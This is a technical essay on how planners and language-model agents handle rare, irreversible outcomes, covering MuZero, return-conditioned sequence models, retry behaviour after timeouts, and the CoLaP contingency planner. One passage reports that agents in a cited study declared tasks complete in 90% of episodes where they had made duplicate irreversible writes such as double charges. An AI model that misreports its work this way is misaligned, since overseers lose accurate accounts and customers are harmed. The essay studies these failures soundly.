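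In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model for five steps with the actions it took, and compares the predictions with what happened. The model's hidden states don't have to resemble real states. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the reward after that.

This freedom could let MuZero account for disasters that it never explicitly represents. In the example of moving tables to server A or B, suppose that each attempt costs 1 and a lost table costs 1,000. After "send to A", a single hidden state represents arrival, timeout and loss. But the actual costs that followed such transfers average about 15.5 per table (1.41 attempts plus 1.41% of 1,000), compared with 3.33 for B. If MuZero learns those averages, it will choose B. MuZero learns the average of the outcomes' values,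 as the Bellman equation requires, whereas an expectation model computes the value of the average outcome.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that a deterministic model can be enough for correct one-step values in a random environment. Surprisingly, a model that draws random outcomes can do worse if it keeps MuZero's training method, a bias that *λ-models* (2023) had already identified. Training compares the value of an outcome $\hat x$ drawn from the model with the value of a real outcome $x'$. The two draws are independent, so the expected squared difference is

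$$E\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x'))^2\big]=\big(E[V(\hat x)]-E[V(x')]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[V(\hat x)]+\mathrm{Var}[V(x')].$$

The middle term penalises the model for predicting outcomes whose values vary. Suppose the true value is −1,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A perfect model has an expected squared error of 19,800, because its predicted disasters rarely coincide with the real ones. A model that values every outcome at −10 has an expected squared error of only 9,900, so training favours it. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the middle term and subtracting it. They also recommend training the value function separately. In their experiments, random models performed better than deterministic ones in some environments.

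### Two planned actions and a bear

The one-step argument fails when the agent plans further ahead. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small problem called AvoidFuzzyBear. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability and then hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running gives 0. The best policy in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, averages 0.5, so the agent should stay at home.

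Now suppose the model learns from an agent that already behaves sensibly in the forest. Its value after "visit" is 0.5, which is correct. But in the data, every hug that followed a visit was a hug with a teddy, so the value after "visit, hug" is 1. The model credits the hug with something that the lucky meeting caused. In symbols, if $s_1$ is the bear and $\pi$ is the policy that produced the data, the model weights each bear by

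$$\frac{T(s_0,\text{visit},s_1)\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'}T(s_0,\text{visit},s_1')\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid s_1')}$$

instead of by $T(s_0,\text{visit},s_1)$ alone. Rezende and colleagues point out that a medical model could make the same mistake and learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

The error grows as the agent improves. If the agent treats each bear correctly with probability $q$, then a share $q$ of its hugs goes to teddies, and the model's value for "visit, hug" is $q-0.5(1-q)$. At $q=0.5$ this is 0.25, the correct value for hugging a bear without knowing which kind it is. At $q=0.9$ it is 0.85. The planner chooses the forest once $q$ exceeds about 73%.

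Replanning limits the damage when an agent meets a grizzly, because it can still run, but it wouldn't help the climber on the roof. Suppose the climber gets a reward of 1 for reaching home, and recorded episodes stop at a fatal fall. Only survivors walk home, so the value after "climb down, walk home" is 1, although the value after "climb down" is 0.6. Looking further ahead can therefore omit an irreversible outcome that the one-step value had correctly included. A penalty at the moment of the fall would avoid some of this, because the model would include it in the predicted reward for climbing.

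Rezende and colleagues found that an exhaustive search with such a model consistently went into the forest, and that it went wrong only when it looked far enough ahead to include the second action. MuZero's search did surprisingly well, and they give several reasons:

- The correct value after "visit" discourages the search from exploring the forest any further.
- The policy favours the agent's usual actions. If grizzlies are more common than teddies, the usual action in the forest is to run, so the search spends less time on hugging.
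- The search averages the values of all the hidden states it visits in a branch, so the correct value keeps some influence until there have been many simulations.
- Some versions of the search also branch on chance events. They look less far ahead with the same number of simulations, so they rely more on the correct value.

None of these removes the error. The averaging looks particularly weak, because two simulations are enough to make the forest look better than staying at home. If the first values the forest at 0.5 and the agent hugs for a reward of 1 in the second, the average is 0.75. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, agents using the faulty model earned visibly less with either kind of search.

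The remedy is for the model to predict what the agent would intend to do after seeing the outcome, and for the planner to branch on that intention before choosing an action. In the forest, the agent intends to hug half the time, which is worth 1, and to run half the time, which is worth 0. The forest is then worth 0.5, so the planner stays at home. The model never has to predict what a bear looks like. However, the agent must sometimes act against its intentions in training, so that the data includes the results of other actions.

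### Separating the agent's choice from chance

Stochastic MuZero takes a more direct approach by splitting each step in two, as Julian Schrittwieser, one of its developers, explains in a blog post (*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, 2022). The action first leads with certainty to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next dice roll. A chance event then leads from the afterstate to the next state.

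The search tree has decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node, the search favours promising actions, as in MuZero. At a chance node, it draws an outcome according to the learned probabilities, so it can't select a favourable outcome as all-outcomes determinization does. To learn the chance events, a network assigns each observed outcome one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is from a given afterstate. The model learned to use a single outcome in Go, where nothing is random, and 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

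The clearest comparison with the deterministic version is on 2048. Guei (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, describes the rules. The player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid, and equal tiles merge. After each slide the game adds a tile to a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. The game ends when no slide is possible. Schrittwieser writes that Stochastic MuZero "strongly outperforms" MuZero here. HyperAI's *2048 On 2048*, a leaderboard, gives these average scores, which look rounded:

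| Program | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Learned, deterministic | 300,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | Learned, with chance events | 500,000 |
| AlphaZero | The game's real rules | 500,000 |

MuZero learned its values from the same kind of experience and still scored about 40% less. This is good evidence that learned values only partly make up for what a single predicted future leaves out.

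In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a conventional program, while searching far fewer positions than the several million GNUbg examines per move. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling the dice. Chess gives a closer test if the planner treats the opponent as part of the environment, because each reply is then an outcome it doesn't control. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* reports that a search over several possible replies significantly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from a fixed set of records.

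These games test planners on common chance outcomes more than on rare ones. The least likely rolls in backgammon are the doubles, each with a probability of 1 in 36. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 50 simulations through the same chance node have a 5% chance of drawing it, and 800 have a 55% chance. If the search never draws it, the planner again depends on the learned value of the afterstate.

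### Sequence models that choose their luck

Two methods from 2021, Trajectory Transformer and Decision Transformer, don't separate the agent's choices from chance. Both learn from recorded episodes in roughly the way a language model learns from text, by predicting the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Trajectory Transformer generates many possible continuations and keeps those with the highest estimated return, or total reward. Decision Transformer takes a target return from the user and, without searching, produces the action that tended to precede that return in the data.

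*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the fault with a one-decision problem, using data from an agent that chose at random.

| Action | Return, half the time | Return, half the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Safe action | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Trajectory Transformer generates all four results, keeps the one with a return of 10, and so gambles. If the user asks Decision Transformer for a return of 10, the highest in the data, it also gambles, because only the gamble ever led to 10. As in all-outcomes determinization, the planner selects a lucky result as if it were part of the action. If the bad result were −1,000,000 instead of −10, both methods would still gamble.

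Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer differ when the good result is unlikely. If the gamble returned 10 only once in 1,000 tries, Decision Transformer would still choose it when given a target return of 10. Trajectory Transformer discards continuations to which it assigns too low a probability, so its behaviour depends on how strict that filter is.

Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a car follows another that brakes hard half the time. When they set Decision Transformer's target to the highest return in the data, it crashed every time the other car braked. With a lower, hand-tuned target, it never crashed. Trajectory Transformer never crashed with its default filter but drove too cautiously. With a looser filter, it failed in about 8% of trials.

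The effect was smaller in a more realistic driving simulator, on routes through a town that was not in the training data:

| Method | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 92.0% |
| Copying the recorded drivers | 95.3% |
| Implicit Q-learning, which uses learned values | 99.0% |

Each figure averages only three training runs, and Decision Transformer's results varied a lot between runs. Still, the method that learned values did best, while the two sequence models did worse than plain copying.

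More data doesn't fix the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gamble that has a 50% chance of paying 1 but averages −2.5, and a safe action that always pays 1. In the data, a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from the gamble. An agent trained to imitate those episodes therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many episodes it learns from.

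Paster and colleagues prove exactly when asking for a result works. With unlimited data, an agent can reliably reach a goal $z$ if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_t\mid\text{history})=p(s_t\mid\text{history},\,z\text{ was reached}).$$

Learning that an episode reached the goal must give no information about how the environment's chance events turned out. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because an episode gets that return only if the gamble paid off.

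Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average that luck can't affect:

1. Sort the episodes into groups. Training rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help predict the environment's responses.
2. Calculate the average return of each group.
3. Train the agent to produce actions from the current state and its group's average, instead of from the return that the episode happened to get.

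In Villaflor's example, all the gambles would go into a group with an average of 0 and all the safe actions into a group with an average of 5, so an agent asked for 5 takes the safe action. The table gives each method's best average reward on three tasks where the maximum is 1. Conservative Q-learning is another method based on learned values.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
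|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, reward for making a 128 tile | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, it never averaged more than 0.2. The other two rows support the theory. ESPER works by bringing back the average return, which also protects MuZero after one step.

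### Imitating success since 2025

Researchers have since treated this weakness as established. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a fundamental limitation and cites a 2022 proof that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strict assumptions, including a nearly deterministic environment. But the idea is now common in language-model training, where developers often collect a model's attempts, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them.

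Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, is more favourable to this idea. If $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ is the old probability of an action, $Q(s,a)$ is its chance of success and $V(s)$ is the average chance of success, then exact imitation of successes gives

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Russo proves that imitating only successful episodes never lowers the success rate. For example, a climber who climbs alone half the time and calls for help the other half survives 80% of the time. After imitating only the survivors, the climber climbs alone 37.5% of the time and survives 85% of the time. The new policy also copies actions that succeeded by luck, and Russo notes that it can't reproduce that luck.

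The guarantee applies only to the success rate, however success is defined. In Villaflor's example, if success means a return of at least 10, imitation raises the success rate from 25% to 50%, but the agent always gambles and its average return falls from 2.5 to 0. If success means a return of at least 4, the agent takes the safe action two-thirds of the time. Russo warns that setting such thresholds can produce larger improvements but risks pursuing the wrong objective.

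Imitating survivors is also slow to reduce exposure to rare hazards. If climbing alone is fatal 1% of the time, one round of imitation lowers the share of solo climbs only from 50% to 49.7%. Russo calls this kind of failure overconservative because the policy hardly changes. It makes nothing worse, but it would take about 100 rounds of exact imitation to bring the share down to 27%.

### Disasters missing from the data

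All these methods depend on what happened in training. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's predictions were less accurate for action sequences it seldom took. When they let the search explore without the policy's guidance, it failed completely in two of three games. The policy normally keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more reliable. Their games had no randomness, so these results are evidence about rare actions rather than rare outcomes.

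An agent can take an action many times without seeing its rare outcome. After 50 transfers to server A, there is a 61% chance that an agent has never seen a loss. Such an agent will estimate the cost of A at about 1.4 per table instead of the true 15.5, and prefer A to B. An agent that has seen exactly one loss will estimate about 29, nearly twice the true cost. Averaged across many agents, the estimates may be roughly right, but most agents will underestimate the cost.

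Searching longer can't correct this. MuZero can learn from losing without lasting harm because it can always start another game. An agent that learns only from its own transfers to a real server has to lose a table before its value estimate for that server can reflect the risk.

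## How language-model agents look ahead and what happens when they retry

Most language-model agents have no search tree and no learned value function. They choose an action, read the response and choose again. Some also predict the result of each action before choosing. Both designs resemble FF-Replan, but only the second replaces an action's possible outcomes with a single prediction.

### Acting, reading and adjusting

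ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, set the pattern for the simpler design. The agent alternates between written reasoning and actions, and uses each response to adjust its plan (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026). Reflexion, from 2023, adds feedback on past failures. The table compares ReAct with FF-Replan and with *R-WoM*, the computer-use agent that imagines one rollout for each candidate action.

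| | FF-Replan | ReAct | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge about actions | Written rules, reduced to certain outcomes | Whatever the language model has learned | A language model's predictions, helped by tutorials |
| Before acting | Finds a complete plan to the goal | Reasons in writing and picks one action | Proposes actions and imagines a few steps after each |
| After an expected result | Takes the next stored action | Reasons again | Proposes and imagines again |
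| After a surprise | Makes a new plan | Reasons again | Proposes and imagines again |

ReAct has no step for imagining outcomes. The model may think ahead in its written reasoning, and even prepare for a failure, but nothing requires it to. ReAct therefore replans as FF-Replan does, but without determinizing the problem.

When a fault persists and the failed call changes nothing, FF-Replan repeats the call indefinitely because it never revises its rules. A language model can read the error message and try something else.

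Reflexion depends on getting another attempt. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, cite it as an example of memory that lasts from one episode to the next. In a benchmark, the next episode can start from a fresh copy of the environment. An agent that wipes a real database can also remember the lesson, but it can apply that lesson only to other databases.

### Predicting the next observation

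*R-WoM* compares several actions only when the agent's choice is uncertain, and drops any that are equivalent to another. It then ranks the predicted outcomes instead of scoring each one separately. On a set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 38.5% with this method and 28.5% without lookahead. Predicting about three steps ahead worked best, whereas FF-Replan plans all the way to the goal.

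Other designs look only one step ahead. The planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) predicts one next state for each of several candidate actions and then picks the best action. With five candidates, this takes seven model calls per step instead of one. Predicting ten outcomes for each action would take 52 calls, which is a practical reason to predict only one. Zhang and colleagues use even fewer predictions. Their agent drafts one action and receives a prediction of the result only if the world model is confident enough. Withholding low-confidence predictions avoids misleading the agent, but it can also leave the agent without a warning when an action really could turn out in several ways.

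| Method | Candidate actions | Outcomes imagined per action | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan, most likely outcome | All available | 1 | To the goal |
| ReAct | 1 | None required | None required |
| R-WoM | 1 or more | 1 | About 3 |
| Beyond State Consistency | Several, such as 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 draft | 1 or none | 1 |

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* defines a text world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns one next state.

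Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured how useful such predictions are. Their agent plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step it samples four candidate actions, and a world model predicts one observation for each distinct candidate. A critic (a learned value function) then estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted state. The table shows success on 274 games.

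| How the agent chose its action | Success |
|---|---|
| Took one sample | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four samples | 56.9% |
| Best predicted observation, untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Best predicted observation, trained world model | 66.4% |
| Best real observation, from a copy of the game | 70.4% |

One predicted observation per action therefore gave most of the benefit of seeing the real result. But ALFWorld is deterministic, so each action has only one possible result from a given state. The agent doesn't know the full state. The model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cabinets, a model that predicts the most likely result of opening each one will predict no mug all five times.

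Gao and colleagues are explicit about the approximation. The true value of an action is an average over next states, and they replace it with the value of one predicted state, $\hat s'$:

$$Q(s,a)=E[V(s')]\approx V(\hat s').$$

Suppose this agent has to move a table using servers A and B from the earlier example. The most likely result with A is arrival, which is worth 1. The most likely result with B is a harmless timeout, which a good critic would value at almost 1 because the agent can try again. The critic never evaluates the state in which the table is lost, so the agent slightly prefers A, although A's true value is at most 0.99 and B's is almost 1. Most-likely-outcome determinization discarded B, whereas the critic values it almost as highly as A.

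Averaging over all the outcomes might not help this agent much either, because the critic's errors could easily obscure a 1% risk of ruin. The servers' correct values differ by only about 0.01. When Gao and colleagues tested the critic on pairs of actions with different success rates, the median gap between its two values was 0.008, and it correctly ranked only 53% of the pairs with gaps below the median.

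The final version of their method uses the world model only in training, where it raised success on ALFWorld from 63.5% to 87.5%. The trained agent acts without lookahead. For each training task, the agent plays one main episode and three branches. It reaches the start of each branch by replaying the same actions from the beginning, which works because the game is deterministic and can restart. The 70.4% result also needed a copy of the game in which to try each action. An agent using a live payment service can't rewind it or test actions in a copy where no real money moves.

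### When a tool stops working

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can find a second route after the first one fails. They created 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for querying those databases. Each question could be answered by at least two separate sets of functions. The agents used an extension of ReAct and had to search for suitable functions. In the failure condition, the researchers disabled the first route and told the agent to try a different function.

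Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. These are old models, and much of the difficulty was in searching. In 53% to 66% of unsuccessful runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 had only three functions to choose from, the failure reduced its accuracy only slightly. So the results show only that agents replan badly when they can't find the alternatives.

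Wang and colleagues also tried removing every correct function. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep going until it ran out of turns. FF-Replan would have stopped as soon as it found no plan.

Newer models do better when the substitute is easy to find. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 300 partly completed tasks, replaced an important tool's response with an error, and added a substitute tool. Each model had to choose the next action. The table gives results for four of the 12 models.

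| Model | Used the substitute | Used another tool | Retried the broken tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% |

Sun and colleagues treat switching to the substitute as the best response. That is sensible if the tool is permanently broken and the failed call did nothing. If the fault is temporary, retrying may be just as good. If the call worked and only its response failed, either retrying or switching may perform the action twice. The benchmark doesn't distinguish these cases, and Sun and colleagues say it doesn't model chance outcomes or their probabilities. The functions in *Hell or High Water* only read data, so a wrong guess only wastes a turn.

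### Paying twice

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier £500. Out of 1,000 such attempts, the service makes and confirms the payment in 960. In 20, the network loses the request and no money moves. In the other 20, the service makes the payment but the network loses the confirmation. The agent gets the same timeout in all 40 cases.

Before the agent pays, the chance that a confirmation will go missing is only 2%, but after a timeout there is a 50% chance that the supplier already has the money. An agent that always retries will therefore pay twice in about 20 of the 1,000 cases. All of this risk comes from retrying, because the first request alone couldn't cause a double payment. The second payment is irreversible if the supplier keeps the money and the agent has no way to recover it.

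The agent pays twice because it treats a missing response as a failed payment. FF-Replan wouldn't make this mistake in its usual setting, because it would observe the supplier's new balance, which would show that the goal had been reached.

Checking the account before retrying solves the problem if the first request has either succeeded or been lost. But a delayed request may arrive after the agent has checked. A more reliable solution is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service recognises a repeat and doesn't carry it out again. The table shows how many payments the supplier receives, assuming the account is always up to date.

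| First request | Retry at once | Check, then retry if missing | Retry with the same key | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paid, confirmation lost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed, arrives later | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this reasoning into a rule. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the first attempt has ended without any effect in every situation that fits everything the agent has observed. This is close to the opposite of determinization, because without a valid key, a single bad possibility is enough to rule out a retry. The rule doesn't depend on probabilities, so it can be too strict. For example, it would forbid retrying a £1 payment without a valid key because of a one-in-a-million chance of paying twice.

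Models can also retry with the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues told models which key protected the original request and then mentioned a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused the right key. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", the related model Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions and made an unprotected retry with the invalid one in 11. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the right key 39 times. The rules were the same in both versions, so the label alone caused the difference.

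### Experiments with lost responses

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the effect of checking before retrying in a simulated office. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Gemini Flash-Lite attempted each task 25 times under each condition. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them, and the simulator added delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts.

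The baseline agent duplicated an action in 72% of runs on the first task and 76% on the second. With a wrapper that checked before retrying and attached keys, both rates fell to 20%. This is good evidence that blind retries are dangerous, but it doesn't show how often a model would choose to retry blindly, because the baseline was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test at a lower fault level, an agent that checked but never retried duplicated actions in about 20% of runs, compared with about 28% for one that checked and then retried. The agent that never retried also completed slightly more tasks, but the samples are too small to rank the two.

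In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let the models decide whether to retry. Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. A duplicate counted even if the agent later reversed it, because a refunded customer had still been charged twice.

When a write succeeded but its response was lost, six frontier models nearly always checked before retrying and duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the original request was still on its way, the frontier models checked, found nothing and sent it again, creating duplicates in 56% of episodes. The rate was lowest for GPT-6 Astra, at 25%, and was 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

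Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Until a delayed request arrives, every check returns the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that is sure to finish the job by some time $T$ when the request is lost must resend it by then. It will do the same when the request is only delayed, and if the original arrives after that, there will be a duplicate. Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

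Giving every write an optional key worked much better. The table shows duplicates for four of the models.

| Fault | Normal tools | Keys available on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Write succeeds, response times out | 9% | 4% |
| Write succeeds, server reports an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch succeeds | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

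These rates apply only after a fault. If one write request in 1,000 were delayed, a 56% duplication rate would mean about one duplicate for every 1,800 writes. The agent's report is unlikely to reveal the duplicate, because agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes that had one.

Sometimes the surrounding software retries an action before the model receives any sign that something went wrong, so a more cautious model wouldn't prevent the retry. When Li added such automatic retries, the share of faulted episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

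Preventing a duplicate also doesn't establish whether the original action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after its actions took effect, using recorded model outputs so that only the software varied. One version prevented every duplicate but didn't look up the result after restarting. In all 100 of these crashes, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. FF-Replan needs the current state to make its next plan, and this software didn't have that information after a crash.

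### Unlikely outcomes and unconsidered ones

The comparison with determinization is strongest for agents that predict results before acting, because they assume one outcome per action. But all the failure experiments above used agents without an explicit world model, and none tested whether a lookahead agent avoids a rare loss. The evidence on duplicates therefore concerns replanning more than prediction.

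After a timeout, Li's agents faced a choice somewhat like the climber's, between a quick action that might cause a duplicate and a slower one that would probably avoid it. The slower option was to ask a human operator, who inspected what had really happened and answered after 15 simulated minutes. When a service offered no way to check whether a write had happened, frontier agents asked the operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated 13% of writes. When they could check, they usually did that instead of asking, and duplicated about 30% of writes that had no key. These agents clearly allow for the possibility that the write has already happened, but often not for the possibility that it is about to happen.

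An agent may resend a timed-out request because it ignores a known chance that the first one will arrive late. It is then determinizing the hidden state, as an agent does when it assumes a volume serves only staging. It may also resend because it doesn't know that requests can arrive late, which is a wrong belief. Li's results fit both explanations, because none of the tools documented how late a request could arrive. A test could separate them by stating in the tool's description that one timed-out request in 100 takes effect up to two hours later. An agent with only a wrong belief should then start asking the operator, while one that ignores small chances would keep resending.

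Agents don't seem to have taken much account of whether an action could be undone. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking whether the first attempt had worked in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible writes in 6.3%. The difference could be chance, but an agent that weighed the possible loss should have been more careful with irreversible writes. Asking for each action to happen exactly once did help. Every task ended with this request, and when Li removed it, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%.

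The fault in the last row of the table is the most similar to the rare outcomes that FF-Replan misses. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has nothing to react to. Only a key attached beforehand can prevent the duplicate. Agents attached a key in 98% of faulted episodes when every write accepted one, so they do take some precautions before anything goes wrong. However, attaching a key takes almost no effort, while the climber had to take an extra step to call for help. Li's experiment doesn't show whether agents would still use keys if each one added a minute to the task.

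## Scoring a plan over several possible outcomes

A planner that predicts several outcomes for each plan can average their costs, much as the Bellman equation does. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, from November 2026, tests whether this helps when some outcomes are irreversible. It compares a planner called CoLaP (contingent latent planning) with planners that predict a single outcome. All the planners use the same world model, so any difference in their results comes from how they score and choose plans.

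### The single-future planner

The world model comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. It compresses each image of the scene into 192 numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding from recent ones and the next action. Training minimises squared error, so the prediction tends towards the average outcome. The published planner works like this:

1. Compute the embedding of an image of the goal.
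2. Draw 300 random action sequences and predict the embedding in which each would end.
3. Score each sequence by the squared distance between that embedding and the goal's.
4. Draw new sequences that resemble the best 30, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Execute the first part of the best sequence, take a new image and plan again.

This resembles FF-Replan, with the average outcome in place of the likeliest one.

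An example from the CoLaP paper shows the danger. An agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by walking straight across thin ice, but the ice has a 50% chance of breaking, which would trap the agent until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing averages $0.5\times 10+0.5\times 50=30$ steps, while going round takes 20. The published planner still crosses because its predicted embedding lies between those of a safe agent and a fallen one and does not show a fall. Even if it did, a fallen agent near the goal would score well.

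More search can't fix this. The developers prove it with a second world in which the ice is safe and crossing always leads to a single outcome, whose embedding is the average of the first world's two outcomes. A planner that uses only average predictions has the same information in both worlds, so it has to act the same way in both. With the numbers above, it loses 10 steps either by crossing in the dangerous world or by going round in the safe one. The proof doesn't cover agents such as MuZero, whose learned values contain extra information about what actually followed each action.

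### How CoLaP scores a plan

CoLaP leaves the world model unchanged and adds a small network that shifts each prediction by a random amount. By feeding the shifted predictions back into the model, it generates eight different futures for each plan. The network trains on the energy score, which is the average distance between a sample and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. Suppose falling and crossing are one unit apart, the real chance of a fall is $p$ and the network's is $q$. The expected score is then

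$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-q(1-q)=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. The network therefore does best by showing falls at their true rate. All candidate plans in a round share the same random numbers, so a plan can't win just because it drew luckier futures.

CoLaP also replaces the distance to the goal with a learned time to the goal, $d$, which can differ between the two directions of a journey. Falling through the ice takes one step. If $d$ were symmetric, climbing back out would also seem to take one step, and then

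$$d(\text{fallen},\text{goal})\le d(\text{fallen},\text{ice})+d(\text{ice},\text{goal})\le 1+d(\text{ice},\text{goal}).$$

A symmetric measure can therefore add at most one step to the estimated time to the goal after a fall, even though the fall makes the goal unreachable for the rest of the episode. CoLaP learns its measure from recorded episodes without rewards or failure labels. Training pushes $d$ up between random pairs of images but keeps it to about 1 for images one step apart in a recording. No recorded agent climbs out of the ice, so no recorded steps keep the estimated time from "fallen" to the goal low, and it rises to a cap of about 50 steps.

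This measure can miss rare bad outcomes because it assumes good luck, as all-outcomes determinization does. It is trained to estimate the fewest steps in which the recorded transitions could lead from one image to another. CoLaP samples futures only five steps ahead on most tasks and relies on this optimistic estimate after that. Replanning helps if the agent can still turn back easily once the ice is within those five steps. Overwriting an archive also wouldn't change the measure, because it doesn't delay arrival.

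Finally, CoLaP lets a plan depend on what the agent will observe. Suppose two doors lead to the goal in 10 steps each, one is locked at random, and trying the wrong one adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while a 2-step detour to a switch that shows which door is open brings the total to 12. A fixed sequence of actions can't use what the switch shows, so the detour would only make it longer. CoLaP gives each candidate plan an alternative ending, sorts the eight futures into two groups by how they will look to the agent after one or two steps, and uses the better ending for each group. Futures that look alike have to share an ending, which stops the planner from using information the agent won't have.

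### Results on nine tasks

The developers tested each method in 200 episodes per task. The method in the middle column of the table below uses CoLaP's time to the goal with one predicted future and no branching.

| Task | Published planner | One future, time to goal | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0% | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| Two doors, one with a cracked floor | 39.0% | 57.5% | 83.5% |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
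| Two doors, one locked | 0% | 60.5% | 71.0% |
| Robot arm, thin danger zone | 60.5% | 67.5% | 92.0% |
| Robot arm, wide danger zone | 57.0% | 69.0% | 90.5% |
| Pushed block can fall into a pit | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
| Carried cube can fall into a hole | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average | 45.4% | 53.6% | 66.8% |

To find out which part of CoLaP mattered, the developers took the ice patch, the cracked floor and the two robot-arm tasks. With the hazard switched off, the single-future planner solves at least 99.5% of these, so nearly all its failures come from the hazard. These are the average success rates with it on:

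| How the planner scores futures | One future | Eight futures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Time to goal | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Distance to goal, with branching | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| Time to goal, with branching | 70.1% | 91.4% |

Seven extra futures add only 6.5 points when the planner scores them by distance, but 21 points when it scores them by time. This matches the server example, in which a planner had to both predict the loss of the archive and assign it a penalty. Branching adds little here because a fall comes without warning. (The paper's main results give a lower average, 80.0%, for several futures without branching on these tasks. Those figures match its separate results for 32 futures, so the table above is probably the fairer comparison.)

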